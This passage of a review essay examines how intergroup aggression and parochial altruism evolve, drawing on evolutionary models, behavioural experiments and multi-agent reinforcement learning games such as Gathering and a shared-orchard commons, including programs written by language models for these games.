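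Without war, each trait is a disadvantage. An altruist gives up 0.01 and gets back less than 0.001 as its share of the benefit, so the non-altruists around it have more children. A parochial individual misses the gains from peaceful meetings, which reach 0.026 when everyone in the other group is tolerant. Having only one of the traits does not help in war either. Parochial non-altruists provoke hostility but do not fight. Tolerant altruists help one another but conquer nobody, and since Choi and Bowles hold group size fixed in peacetime, a prosperous group leaves no more descendants than a poor one. Only groups with many members who have both traits win wars and settle the losers' land with their children.

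Choi and Bowles calculate that a fighter would have substantially more offspring on average if it switched to another type, even after accounting for the higher risk that its group would then lose a war. The combination still survives because wars break out between unequal groups. The winners have more fighters than the losers, so the fighters' sacrifice mostly benefits groups with many other fighters.

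The simulated populations spent most of their time in one of two states:

| | Peaceful state | Warlike state |
|---|---|---|
| Altruists, and likewise parochials | about 15% | about 85% |
| Members who are both, and so fight | 4% | two-thirds |
| Meetings that turn hostile | 24% | three-quarters |

The gains and losses are the same in both columns. Chance events, such as an unusual run of migrations or pairings, occasionally push a population from one state to the other, and the change can take fewer than 200 generations. War is most frequent during the change, when 40 to 70 percent of the population are fighters, because groups then differ most in strength. When nearly everyone is a fighter, many hostile meetings end in a standoff.

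### What the result depends on

When Choi and Bowles varied their model's assumptions, larger groups and more migration reduced the number of fighters and the deaths from war, because both make groups more alike. Deadlier defeats increased both. How much altruists lost and their group gained from altruism made little difference. The results therefore depend mainly on groups staying small and distinct, and on the winners' descendants replacing a large part of the losing group.

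The amount of war that Choi and Bowles's model requires is open to dispute. In the model's warlike state, fighting kills 3.6 percent of the population in each generation, and they compare this with an estimate more than three times as high for early foragers. That estimate comes from the kind of ethnographic and archaeological evidence over which researchers who think war has deep evolutionary roots disagree with those who think it is more recent.

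The model also makes two less obvious assumptions. First, groups can grow only by conquest, so war is the only way for a group to turn its members' altruism into extra descendants. Altruism can also spread when more altruistic groups send out more migrants, which Choi and Bowles left out to isolate the role of war. Leaving it out makes altruism harder to evolve in their model, but it also means that the model cannot show whether altruism could have spread peacefully. Second, tolerant altruists do not fight even when another group attacks them. If they defended their homes, a group could protect itself without being hostile to anyone, and the case for parochialism would be weaker.

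Choi and Bowles say there is no evidence that genes for these traits exist. They claim only that such genes, if they exist, could have evolved together with war.

### Starting wars and winning them

*War and the evolution of belligerence and bravery* (Lehmann and Feldman, 2008) separates two traits that the earlier model combines. Belligerence makes a man's group more likely to attack another group, and bravery makes it more likely to win, whether attacking or defending. Both traits reduce his own chances of surviving to reproduce.

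Their analysis rests on Hamilton's rule, by which a costly behaviour spreads when

r × b > c

where c is the net cost to the individual, b the benefit to others in the group, and r their genetic relatedness, meaning how much more likely they are than random members of the population to carry the same gene. For large groups, the conditions for the two traits to spread come out as

belligerence: cost ÷ added chance of attacking < u × K

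bravery: cost ÷ added chance of winning < 2 × K

Here u is the probability that an attack succeeds. K, which is the same in both conditions, rises with the amount winners take from losers and falls as groups get larger or migration increases.

Since u, the probability that an attack succeeds, cannot exceed 1, selection for bravery is at least twice as strong as selection for belligerence. If half of all attacks succeed, it is four times as strong. Belligerence is beneficial only when an attack succeeds, while bravery helps in both attack and defence. Selection therefore favours capable fighters under a wider range of conditions than it favours people who start fights, although bravery has no benefit unless somebody attacks. People do seem to treat attack and defence differently. In the survey experiments in *The Evolutionary Psychology of War* (Lopez, 2017), willingness to join a conflict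 depended heavily on which of the two the scenario described.

Lehmann and Feldman also find that either extra mates for the victorious men or extra territory for the winning group can drive the evolution of both traits. The women of the group can raise more children on the added land, much as births rose at Ngogo after the chimpanzees there expanded their territory. Territory can favour the traits even if the men gain no offspring of their own from the conquest, because the women who benefit are likely to be their relatives.

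The two models differ on the role of relatedness. Choi and Bowles say that their result does not depend on favouring close kin, because groups are large and both mating and migration are random. Lehmann and Feldman recalculated the selection on belligerence with relatedness set to zero and found it much weaker. Their explanation is persuasive. Relatedness can matter even if people don't recognise their kin. If most people stay where they were born, the members of a group share recent ancestors, so when a gene leads its carrier to die for the group, the people saved often carry copies of it.

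They find that costly bravery can evolve in groups with as many as 50 adults of each sex when a tenth of each generation migrates. But they assume that fathers, in effect, decide how brave their sons will be. A father loses less genetically by risking a son than the son does by risking himself, and they estimate that leaving the choice to the sons could halve the selection for bravery. *Intrafamily and intragenomic conflicts in human warfare*, a later study that builds on their model, says theorists have paid little attention to who influences the decision to go to war and how those people's interests differ.

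Selection for belligerence and bravery also depends on what the winners do after a victory. Lehmann (2011), in *The Demographic Benefits of Belligerence and Bravery*, compared victories in which the winners' offspring take over places in the defeated group with victories in which the winners carry off resources and their own group grows for a generation. Selection for both traits was stronger when the winners' offspring moved in, even though he set the immediate gain in numbers equal in the two cases.

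How victory depends on effort can matter even more in large groups. If the result depends on the ratio of the two sides' efforts, one more brave member barely changes the odds of winning in a group of a thousand, so selection for bravery fades as groups grow. If it depends on the difference between their efforts, an extra fighter adds as much to the lead in a large group as in a small one. Lehmann shows that costly bravery can then evolve in groups of any size.

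### Do people have these two traits?

According to Rusch and colleagues, the evidence is mixed for the model's assumptions about how frequent, brutal and structured early conflicts were. Critics also object that models of this kind can favour fighters in ways that are not obvious, either because fighters gain directly from victory or because the assumptions make group members closely related. If so, the fighters' behaviour needs no new explanation, because self-interest and help to relatives would already account for it.

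Böhm, Glowacki and colleagues (2025), in *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict*, go further and say that most scholars now find the genetic version of the Choi and Bowles model implausible. They consider another version still worth testing, in which people's preferences change through experience and culture within a lifetime or a few generations. To do this they write a person's preferences as

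U = x + αxᵢ + γxₒ

where x is the person's own payoff, xᵢ that of a member of the same group and xₒ that of an outsider. The number α measures how much the person cares about group members and γ how much about outsiders. Anyone with γ below α favours the in-group. Only someone with γ below zero wants outsiders to do worse. A person with α = 0.5 and γ = 0.2 shows favouritism without hostility, and one with α = 0.5 and γ = −0.2 shows both.

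Earlier experiments estimated γ by asking people to divide money between themselves and others. This method fails with selfish people, who keep everything regardless of who the other person is. Böhm and colleagues therefore added choices in which participants divided money between a group member and an outsider and got nothing themselves. Their five studies included a total of 1,121 people.

Altruism and parochialism were separate traits. In games where people could pay to help their own side and hurt the other, both traits were associated with paying more. This was true of 193 fans of two rival German football clubs and of 425 supporters of the two main American parties. The effects were small, with the statistical models explaining 12 percent of the variation among the fans and 4 percent among the party supporters.

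In the German and American samples, people who gave more to a group member also tended to treat the two groups more equally, with correlations of around 0.5, contrary to what the term "parochial altruism" suggests. The most common combination, found in 43 percent of all measurements, was concern for others with equal treatment of both groups. Another 14 percent combined concern for others with a mild preference for the in-group. Four combinations, none of which involved strong parochialism, accounted for 94 percent of the measurements.

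Böhm and colleagues then tested whether conflict makes people both more altruistic and more parochial, as the model predicts. They visited the Nyangatom of Ethiopia, who fight often and sometimes lethally with their neighbours. Of 61 participants near the border, 54 percent had taken part in violent conflict in the previous six months, compared with 16 percent of 50 participants further inland. The border group was more altruistic but no more parochial. Nearly everyone in both places mildly favoured the in-group, so people inland may have found the enemy just as threatening.

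Their American study of 236 people found the reverse. Participants made choices about the pair of groups they saw as most in conflict and the pair they saw as least in conflict. They were slightly more parochial with the first pair but no more altruistic. The same person's parochialism therefore depended on who the outsiders were, whereas the original model gives each individual a single level of hostility to all other groups.

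Field experiments in Northern Ireland raise another difficulty by showing that conflict does not always make people more generous, even to their own group. Antonio Silva and Ruth Mace, in *Inter-Group Conflict and Cooperation*, measured charitable giving before, during and after sectarian riots. Rusch and colleagues report that donations to the donor's own side's institutions, the other side's institutions and neutral institutions all fell during the violence.

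### Harm that brings no gain

In the intergroup prisoner's dilemma, a laboratory game for two teams, players can keep their money or pay it into a pool that benefits their teammates and takes money from the other team. A player who pays in could want to help teammates, hurt the other team, or both. *"In-group love" and "out-group hate" as motives for individual participation in intergroup conflict* (Halevy, Bornstein and Sagiv, 2008) added a second pool that gives teammates the same benefit without affecting the other team. A player who still chooses the harmful pool harms outsiders without getting anything extra for the team.

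Few people chose to harm outsiders when they could help their teammates without doing so. In *"Ingroup love" and "outgroup hate" in intergroup conflict between natural groups* (Weisel and Böhm, 2015), players could contribute to a pool that helped their teammates but harmed the other group. Contributions to it were about 30 percent when it was the only way to help teammates, and about 6 percent when players also had a pool that helped teammates harmlessly. Most of the apparent aggression was therefore an effort to help teammates.

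Those players belonged to artificial teams with no history, which might explain their restraint. Weisel and Böhm repeated the experiment with 395 German football fans, each of whom decided what to do with €40. This time 23 percent chose the harmful pool even though the peaceful one was available. But the proportion did not depend on whether the other team supported a hated rival or the participant's own club, which suggests that dislike of the rival was not the motive.

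Dislike did matter when the choice was between helping outsiders and leaving them out. In a second version of the game, players could contribute to a pool that benefited both teams or, at the same cost, to one that benefited only their own. Against the fiercest rivals, 60 percent of participants chose the pool that benefited only their own team. In a similar study of 1,550 students who supported mainstream German parties, some faced a team of supporters of the far-right NPD. Of those who contributed anything, about half harmed the NPD supporters when they could, and 85 percent refused to help them when they could do so at no extra cost.

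The best evidence for unprovoked harm comes from Cacault, Goette and colleagues (2015), in *Do we harm others even if we don't need to?*. They suspected that people in the earlier games held back because they expected the other team to retaliate, so they gave one team a victim that could not respond. Teams of three, in coloured shirts, played six rounds. In each round the 48 potential aggressors received 30 units and could divide them among four uses:

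| Use of one unit | Effect on own team | Effect on the other team |
|---|---|---|
| Keep it | The player has 1 | None |
| Project A | Members share 2 | None |
| Project B | Members share 2 | Loses 1 |
| Project C | Nothing | Loses 1 |

On average, participants put about 9 units into A, 5 into B and 1 into C. Project B gives the team nothing that A does not, and C achieves nothing except harm to the other team. When asked afterwards, 17 of the 33 people who had used B said they did so at least partly to harm the other team, as did most of the 18 who had used C.

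So some people will harm outsiders for no material gain, at least when the outsiders, like the lone victims of chimpanzee raids, cannot hit back. The experiment does not show that aggressors harmed the victims for belonging to another group, since they could not selectively harm their own teammates or harm a neutral third party. Giving people a way to hurt strangers may also prompt some of them to use it. Still, the amounts were larger than confusion would easily explain, and contributions to the team held up better in later rounds than in teams without the harmful options.

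### Spite when the score is relative

A player who uses Project C loses a unit and gains nothing from it unless they care about being ahead. Choi and Bowles make a similar point about an experiment in Papua New Guinea, in which people could pay to punish someone who had been ungenerous. Each unit they spent took three from the target. The punisher ended up poorer, but when the target was an outsider, the punisher's group improved its position relative to the target's group.

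Relative reward turns that comparison into the agent's own payoff. With a single rival, an attack pays whenever the victim loses more than the attacker, but with several rivals the gain is diluted. Suppose an agent in a population of N pays c to inflict a loss of h on one of its N − 1 rivals, and its reward is its own payoff minus the average payoff of those rivals. Its own payoff falls by c, but the average it subtracts falls by h/(N − 1). The act therefore changes its reward by

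−c + h/(N − 1)

and pays when h is more than N − 1 times c. With c = 1 and h = 3, the prices in Papua New Guinea, the results are:

| What the agent's reward measures | Change after the attack |
|---|---|
| Own payoff | −1 |
| Own payoff minus that of one rival | −1 + 3 = +2 |
| Own payoff minus the average of three rivals | −1 + 3/3 = 0 |
| Own payoff minus the average of nine rivals | −1 + 3/9 ≈ −0.67 |
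| Mean of own team of five minus mean of a rival team of five | −1/5 + 3/5 = +0.4 |

With nine rivals, the attack mostly benefits bystanders. The attacker and the victim lose four points between them, so the rival average that each of the other eight agents subtracts from its own score falls by 4/9. Each bystander gains about 0.44 while the attacker loses 0.67, so every agent has an incentive to leave the attacking to others.

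Sorting the same ten agents into two teams of five removes this problem because it leaves no bystanders. Each agent is either on the attacker's side and gains 0.4 or on the victim's side and loses 0.4. The attacker's loss, c, and the victim's loss, h, are both divided by five, so team size affects how large the advantage is but not whether there is one. The attack benefits the attacker's team whenever h exceeds c, whereas h would have to exceed nine times c if the ten agents were ranked individually.

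In teams, an attacker's incentive also depends on who the victim is. The next table compares a team that earns its own mean payoff with one that earns its mean minus the other team's. In each case, an agent gives up 1 unit of its own payoff to change another agent's by 3.

| Action | Reward is own team's mean | Reward is own mean minus rivals' mean |
|---|---|---|
| Give 3 to a teammate | +0.4 | +0.4 |
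| Take 3 from a teammate | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Give 3 to a rival | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| Take 3 from a rival | −0.2 | +0.4 |

Rewarding agents with their own team's mean payoff encourages in-group favouritism, because they gain from helping teammates but not from helping or harming rivals. Subtracting the rivals' mean from that reward adds hostility, because harming a rival then benefits an agent exactly as much as helping a teammate. A developer who pools rewards within teams would create the incentive for favouritism, and one who also ranks the teams against each other would create both incentives.

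Ranking teams can encourage attacks because it leaves few competing sides. If K teams compete and each team's score has the average of the others subtracted from it, an attack raises the attacking team's score when the damage h exceeds (K − 1) times the attacker's own loss c. With ten agents in five teams of two, h would have to be more than four times c, so the agents would not attack at a ratio of three to one. Two individuals scored against each other have a stronger incentive to attack (+2) than any member of the two teams of five.

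All of this assumes that reward depends on an average. If only first place earns a reward, only the rivals near the top matter. An agent with 11 points can give up 1 point to remove 3 of the leader's 12 and win by 10 to 9, no matter how many others are far behind.

### Spiteful preferences that last

The formula for relative reward also describes natural selection in a small population. If the number of places in the next generation is fixed, a type spreads by leaving more offspring than its competitors, which it can do by reducing theirs. Giving up one offspring so that a rival has three fewer is advantageous in a population of two but strongly disadvantageous in a population of a thousand, because the other 998 members are unharmed.

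Konrad and Morath (2012) model conflict between two groups, using a definition of evolutionary stability designed for small populations. They find a trade-off between altruism toward the in-group and spite toward the out-group, because one victory satisfies both motives. Suppose two teams of five compete, and each member of the winning team gets a prize worth v while the losers get nothing. Someone who values each teammate's prize at half of their own, and is indifferent to the rivals, values a victory at v + 4 × 0.5v = 3v. Someone who is indifferent to teammates, but values each rival's loss at 0.4 of their own prize, values it at v + 5 × 0.4v, which is also 3v. Both will fight equally hard, so selection that acts only on how hard they fight favours neither.

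In a large population, hurting one rival no longer improves an individual's relative position noticeably. Spite can still be stable there if it changes how rivals behave. The economist Alex Possajennikov showed this in *On the Evolutionary Stability of Altruistic and Spiteful Preferences* (2000). In the kind of game he analysed, two players choose efforts x and y, and the first player's material payoff is

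x(m + ky − x)

with the roles reversed for the second. The number m is positive, and k, between −1 and 1, measures how one player's effort affects the other. Each player acts to maximise its own payoff plus a times the other's payoff, but evolution rewards only the material payoff. The stable value of a is

a = k/(2 − k)

If k is positive, more effort by one player helps the other, and stable preferences are altruistic. If k is negative, more effort by one player hurts the other, as when two firms oversupply the same market, and stable preferences are spiteful.

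For m = 10 and k = −0.5, the stable value is a = −0.2, and the material payoffs are:

| | Other player selfish | Other player spiteful |
|---|---|---|
| **Selfish** | 16.00 | 15.58 |
| **Spiteful** | 16.07 | 15.63 |

A spiteful player does slightly better than a selfish one, whether its opponent is selfish or spiteful, because the opponent sees that it will push hard and backs off. But two spiteful players each do worse than two selfish players would, so these preferences form a Prisoner's Dilemma.

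In a large population, this kind of spite has an advantage only if rivals can recognise it and adjust to it. A selfish player that mistakes a spiteful opponent for a selfish one does not back off, and the spiteful player then earns 15.96, less than the 16.00 it would have earned by being selfish.

The result also assumes that players always respond optimally to each other, given their preferences. DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton (2022) review these models in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* and point out that evolution could instead produce individuals who follow some other rule, which can make both altruism and spite unstable. They address this by penalising each strategy for its complexity. In a single unchanging game, the simplest successful strategy is a fixed action, and an individual that always pushes hard doesn't need to care how its rival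 fares. When individuals face many different games, a fixed action does badly in some of them, so having preferences and working out the best action each time can be worth the extra complexity. Those preferences can include a wish for others to do badly if, in most of the games, each side's actions hurt the other.

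## Aggression over scarce resources in learning agents

Learning agents can become aggressive without any preference about how others fare. Leibo and colleagues showed this in Gathering, a game where agents collect apples and benefit from firing at a rival only if it gets them more apples.

### Apples and beams

In Gathering, two players share a grid for 1,000 steps at a time. At each step, a player receives an image of the squares around and ahead of it, then moves in one of four directions, turns left or right, stands still or fires its beam.

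The researchers varied how plentiful apples are by changing how long they take to grow back. They also varied how long a player stays out of the game after being hit twice. They call a long removal a high "conflict cost" because the victim loses more, but it also gives the attacker more time alone with the apples.

They measured aggressiveness as the number of times the agents fired, divided by the time both were in play. The measure includes shots that missed. It can also include accidental shots, because agents in training take some actions at random to explore. By the end of training, they did so a tenth of the time. With eight actions available, even an agent that never chose to fire would have fired about once in 80 steps at that stage.

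After 40 million steps of training, agents fired often when apples were scarce or removals were long, and less often when apples were plentiful or removals were short. These differences appeared early. When further training changed an agent's firing rate, the rate almost always rose.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why both settings matter. Suppose an attack takes five steps and the attacker gives up half an apple on each. While the victim is away, the attacker collects an extra fifth of an apple per step if apples are scarce, or nothing extra if they are plentiful. The discount factor γ makes later apples count for less.

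| Setting | Cost of attacking | Gain from attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce apples, 25-step removal, γ = 0.99 | 2.45 | 4.23 |
| Scarce apples, 5-step removal, γ = 0.99 | 2.45 | 0.93 |
| Plentiful apples, 25-step removal, γ = 0.99 | 2.45 | 0 |
| Scarce apples, 25-step removal, γ = 0.9 | 2.05 | 1.10 |

Only the first attack benefits the attacker. So premise 3, that competition in training makes harming others advantageous, holds in Gathering under some settings but not others, although the two players compete for the same apples in all of them.

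### From trained agents to a payoff matrix

To find out whether Gathering is a social dilemma, Leibo and colleagues treated whole trained policies as if they were single moves:

1. They trained agents in many versions of the game.
2. They labelled agents from versions with plentiful apples and short removals "cooperators", and agents from versions with scarce apples and long removals "defectors".
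3. They drew agents at random from both sets and had them play one another for an episode, in every combination.
4. They repeated this until the average scores settled. The averages gave the four payoffs R, S, T and P for the version of the game in which the matches took place.

Not every version was a social dilemma, but most of those that were took the form of a Prisoner's Dilemma. Greed favoured aggression because a player that removed a peaceful rival had all the apples to itself. Fear also favoured it because two aggressive players tended to take turns removing each other, so each had some time alone with the apples, whereas a peaceful player facing an aggressive one had none.

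This is stronger evidence for premise 3 than the firing rates alone, because the aggressive policies earned more against both kinds of opponent in those versions of the game. But it compares only the two extremes, and an agent that fired occasionally, or only after an attack, might have done better than either.

### When cooperation is the harder skill

The same team built a second game, Wolfpack, in which two wolves chase a third player, the prey. When either wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a set distance receives a reward, which is larger if both wolves are within that distance. Defecting in this game means hunting alone, which deprives the partner of a share of the reward but does not otherwise harm it.

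The wolf agents hunted together more when the bonus for a joint capture was larger and when the distance that counted as "together" was greater. Some learned to meet first and then hunt as a pair, while others learned to find the prey and wait beside it for their partner.

Wolfpack also produced Prisoner's Dilemmas, along with games in which only greed or only fear gave players a reason to defect. A payoff matrix can therefore make Gathering and Wolfpack look like the same problem. But when Leibo and colleagues changed the agents and not the game, the results differed:

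| Change to the agents | Attacks in Gathering | Hunting alone in Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| Future rewards count for more | More | More |
| Larger store of past experience to learn from | Fewer | Less |
| Larger neural network | More | Less |

"Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas" attributes the effect of network size to how hard each behaviour is to learn. In Gathering, collecting apples peacefully hardly depends on what the other player does, but hitting a moving rival requires tracking it and aiming. In Wolfpack, hunting alone is simpler than coordinating with a partner. In both games, the larger network made the harder behaviour more common.

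They also explain the effect of experience in terms of learning. In Gathering, extra experience of the other player improved agents' dodging more than their aim, and in Wolfpack it gave them more chances to learn to hunt as a pair.

Greater capability therefore has no fixed effect on aggression. It favours whichever behaviour is harder to learn, whether that is attacking or cooperating. These networks were also tiny, with two layers of 32 units by default. If difficulty is the right explanation, the effect of size should fade in systems that can easily learn either behaviour, and their choice should then depend on which one earns more reward.

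### Twelve agents on a shared stock

Apples in Gathering grow back on a timer, no matter how many the players take, whereas a group that harvests fish or pasture too fast destroys its own supply. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, put twelve agents in an orchard that could be depleted in this way. An apple's chance of growing back at each step depended on how many other apples remained within two squares of it: 10 percent with more than four, 5 percent with three or four, 1 percent with one or two, and zero with none. Once the agents had stripped an area, it stayed bare until the episode ended.

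Each agent had a beam that put anyone it hit out of the game for 25 steps. As in Gathering, a hit brought no points and cost the victim none directly. Behaviour went through three phases during training:

- For about 900 episodes the agents wandered, collected apples and gradually stopped firing, because firing brought them nothing. Apples stayed plentiful.
- Then they became too good at harvesting. They stripped the orchard about halfway through each episode, and at the worst point they collected less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random.
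- From about episode 1,500 they began to fire at one another when apples were scarce. The attacks then spread to situations in which apples were more and more plentiful. Over the same period the harvest recovered, and it eventually rose slightly above its original level.

Attacks and harvests rose together because agents that were out of the game could not pick apples. With fewer agents harvesting at once, the apples had time to grow back. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, the agents often used up the apples before the episode ended.

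No agent's reward included the health of the orchard, so this benefit to the group was a side effect. The agents also fired more than was good for the group. After 3,000 episodes, an agent did better with a policy that used the beam than with one that didn't, whatever the other eleven did. If each followed that incentive, all twelve would fire, but the average harvest was highest when only five did.

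The results do not show why attacks spread to times when apples were plentiful. The agents may have carried over a habit from times of scarcity, or they may have been protecting future apples. In this orchard, an apple left on the tree helps others grow, so an agent that drives off a rival while apples are plentiful protects its own future harvest.

In another experiment, only one of the twelve agents could fire. It took over a small territory, kept the others out and harvested slowly enough for the apples to grow back. It collected more than the other eleven, which generally exhausted the rest of the map. When all twelve could fire and walls divided the orchard into regions, each with a single entrance, the first agent to learn to guard a region took most of the rewards for a long time. The others eventually caught up if the regions were equally productive, but never did if one region was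 richer.

The commons study supports the Gathering result in a different apple-collecting environment, but the two studies are not fully independent. Three researchers worked on both studies, which used the same learning algorithm and the same small neural network.

### Why patience can favour either peace or attack

In Gathering, agents that gave more weight to future rewards attacked more. Leibo and colleagues suggest that this is because an attack takes time now and brings apples only later, as the last row of the first table illustrates. When apples grew back faster than one agent could pick them, even patient agents did not learn to attack.

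Game theorists usually expect patience to have the opposite effect. In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) work out when cooperation is stable among agents that learn from reward. One of their cases is a repeated game in which a player can give up c in reward so that the other gains b. Each player follows a rule called win-stay, lose-shift, cooperating if both made the same choice in the last round and defecting otherwise.

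Suppose both players are cooperating and one defects once. It gets b in that round because it has paid nothing. The mismatch leads both to defect in the next round, when each gets 0, and after that both cooperate again. If it had cooperated throughout, it would have got b − c in each of the two rounds. Cooperating is therefore better when

(b − c) + γ(b − c) > b

which simplifies to

γ > c/(b − c)

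With b = 5 and c = 1, the players need a discount factor above 0.25. Geng and colleagues derive similar conditions for players who know one another's reputations, and for players whose defection degrades their shared environment. In each case, cooperation becomes stable once players value the future enough. Similarly, in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), where language-model agents exchange gossip about one another, most models cooperated more in a giving game as the discount factor rose from 0.1 to 0.99.

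The two findings are compatible because more patient agents give more weight to the later consequences of their actions. In Geng and colleagues' games, no action removes a rival, and a defector still faces its partner, its reputation or a degraded environment in the next round. In Gathering, a successful attack temporarily removes the rival, which cannot retaliate until it returns.

McBride and Skaperdas (2014), in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, had already analysed the extreme case, in which the loser never returns. (The possibility that valuing the future harms cooperation goes back at least to Skaperdas and Syropoulos (1996), in *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?*.) In their model, two sides compete for a prize in every period. If they settle, they share the prize, but each must keep paying e for arms. If they fight, they destroy an amount D of the prize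 once, and the winner then has the whole prize in every later period without needing arms. When the chance of another period is always p, the expected number of future periods is p/(1 − p), and fighting pays when

2e × p/(1 − p) > D

The left side is the total both would spend on arms in future periods if they stayed at peace. The more future periods there are likely to be, the more arms spending a single destructive fight saves.

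McBride and Skaperdas tested the prediction on 72 participants at the University of California, Los Angeles. In their game, the prize was 100 points, each player spent 30 points on arms, and a fight destroyed 30 points. With these numbers, fighting is the better choice when p exceeds one third. Participants chose between "split" and "flip", without any mention of war, and a fight started if either player chose "flip".

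| Chance of another round | Expected points if both settle | Expected points from a fight | Choices to fight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 5 | 27% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 55 | 63% |
| 0.75 | 80 | 155 | 66% |

Gathering falls between games in which a rival always comes back and games in which it never does, because victims are removed only temporarily and can fire back when they return. The threat of retaliation might have deterred attacks, but the agents' networks received only the current image and had no memory of earlier steps. A returning victim therefore could not treat its attacker differently from a player that had never fired. The agents that learned win-stay, lose-shift, by contrast, could respond to what had just happened. Researchers could test this explanation by giving Gathering agents a memory and varying the removal time. If it is correct, more patient agents should attack less when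 removals are short and more when removals are long.

Patience did not keep Perolat's agents from depleting the apples either. Their discount factor was 0.99, well above the thresholds that Geng and colleagues find for pairs. Group size may be part of the reason. In one of Geng's games, members of a group pay into a shared pool, and each defector makes the pool more likely to become less productive. With the returns used in their simulations, cooperation is stable only in groups of up to four, because each member of a larger group has less influence on what happens next. The commons is a different game, but each of its twelve agents likewise had little control over whether the apples lasted.

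Geng and colleagues and Leibo and colleagues use "batch" to mean different things, so their findings on batch size do not conflict. Leibo's team, which finds that larger batches reduce attacks, uses the word for the whole store of past experience, by default 100,000 steps. Geng's team uses it for the few interactions behind a single update, and finds that smaller batches help agents escape from mutual defection. A smaller batch of this kind adds random variation that can push agents out of a bad pattern.

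### Trade and tolerated theft

Agents that need what others have can also learn to trade. In *Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Garbus and Pollack (2023) built a game in which four agents gather fruit and greens. An agent earns 1 point per step for eating both foods together but only 0.1 for eating one alone. The two foods grow on opposite sides of the map, and a day is just long enough to clear one patch. At night, agents lose up to 10 points per step unless they stay by a campfire. They can pick up and put down food, but the game has no command for trading.

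For tens of thousands of rounds of training, the agents sat by the fire and ate what they had gathered. Then they began to exchange food. In four of the five main trials, they formed two pairs. Each partner put half a unit of food on its own square, then crossed to the other's square and picked up the food there. This protects both partners because an agent whose partner offers nothing has time to go back and reclaim its food. When the researchers took control of agents and tried to cheat, the partner withdrew its offer every time. Outsiders were harder to guard against. Acting as outsiders, the researchers stole from seven of the eight pairs.

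In the fifth trial, one agent gathered both foods and had little need to trade, two others shared a patch of fruit, and a fourth had a whole patch of greens. The greens gatherer learned to drop some greens away from the fire. One fruit gatherer went to collect them while the greens gatherer traded with the other. Garbus and Pollack then took control of the greens gatherer and left no greens away from the fire. The fruit gatherer that usually collected them now got in the way of the trade and took food that the other fruit gatherer had put down for the greens gatherer.

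They compare this to tolerated theft, a term from studies of food sharing for letting others take food that isn't worth defending. The behaviour also shows that agents don't need a weapon to harm one another. When one agent could spoil a trade, the others gave it food to keep it from doing so.

Trade depended on long periods of contact. When Garbus and Pollack reduced the night penalty from 10 to 3, agents stayed out late to gather both foods themselves and traded less. With no penalty, some agents dropped food they would never eat, but the others rarely gave anything in return. The agents earned most in total under the harshest penalty, which kept them near the same agents night after night.

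When the researchers kept an agent's usual trading partner away from the fire, some agents traded almost as much with a member of the other pair, but many traded nothing. A simpler explanation than in-group favouritism is that the agents had little practice trading with anyone else.

These results show that scarcity can lead to exchange when agents need different things from one another and keep meeting. The game gave agents no way to attack, so we can't tell whether they prefer trade to violence. In Gathering, there is only one kind of apple, so the players have nothing to trade.

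### When language models write the policies

Leibo's agents started with no knowledge of the game and had to learn to aim, whereas a language model can write a complete strategy at once. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Gallego (2026) had two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, write programs for a ten-agent version of Gathering. All ten agents ran the same program, and Gallego instructed each model to maximise the reward per agent. The model then revised its program three times using the results. In one condition it received only the average reward. In the other it also received measures of efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace, but no instruction to improve them.

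Given only the average reward, the models wrote programs that assigned each agent a strip of the orchard but also contained elaborate combat rules. In one example, an agent fired whenever a shot would remove a rival, chased wounded rivals within eight squares, and fled when one more hit would remove it. With the social measures, the programs assigned each agent the apples it could reach before anyone else, and no agent fired. The harvests were almost the same. Gemini's programs collected 4.58 apples per step with the reward alone and 4.59 with the social measures, and Claude's collected 3.47 and 3.53.

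The combat rules are puzzling because fighting could not improve the model's score. The score was the average over all ten agents, so every successful attack removed one of the model's own harvesters. The models may have drawn on what they had already learned about such games, or on the prompt. Gallego describes the prompt's framing as neutral, but the prompt used the word "rivals" for the agents that the beam removes and included a ready-made function for "exploitative" play. If either explanation is right, the aggression in these programs came from imitation or suggestion rather than competition.

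A follow-up, *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (Gallego, 2026), used a coding agent to rewrite the prompts, feedback and helper functions given to the program-writing model, keeping only changes that raised the total harvest. In a four-agent version of Gathering, all four runs ended with the agents using territories and with harvests of about 2.5 apples per step, up from starting values between 0.03 and 2.42. The coding agent's new prompts included the advice that agents running the same program should never use the beam.

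That advice is correct for these agents, but it doesn't carry over to agents with separate interests. Gallego points out that a shared program turns the dilemma into a coordination problem, because one author decides for every agent and is judged on their total score. The peaceful orchards show that a language model can find a good division of territory when attacks bring no gain. They don't show what would happen if four models each wrote a program for one agent and received only that agent's score.

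Scarcity also has no simple effect on language models that act as agents. When *The Energy Society* (2026) halved the number of available jobs in a survival simulation, the larger models lasted fewer rounds on average, but three small models stayed active to the end.

### Rivals without groups

These experiments are relevant to premise 3 because they show that competition for a resource can make harming others rewarding for agents that start with no hostility, if the resource is scarce and the victim stays away long enough. They do not test premise 4, that agents direct harm along group lines, because the agents that learned to attack did so as individuals.

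Gathering has only two players, so an attacker has no choice of victim. The commons has twelve, but each agent saw itself as blue and all the others as red. An agent therefore could not tell its rivals apart by appearance or remember which of them had not attacked it. It could learn to fire at a red square near its apples, whichever of the other eleven agents that was.

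## How learning agents form coalitions and tell members from outsiders

Intergroup aggression requires groups, which a designer can create by assigning agents to permanent teams, as in most team games. Agents might also form groups of their own, the smallest being a coalition of two against a third. Competition seems to encourage such coalitions, because two agents acting together can usually beat one. Yet standard learning agents tend to fail to form them, because each partner has an incentive not to cooperate.

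### Two against one

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, analysed three-player games in which the payoffs always add up to the same total. The three players cannot all gain at once, but two can gain at the expense of the third. An alliance dilemma exists when the third player's policy is fixed and the remaining game between the other two is a social dilemma. Hughes and colleagues call the dilemma "strict" if mutual cooperation also beats an even chance of exploiting and being exploited (2R > T + S).

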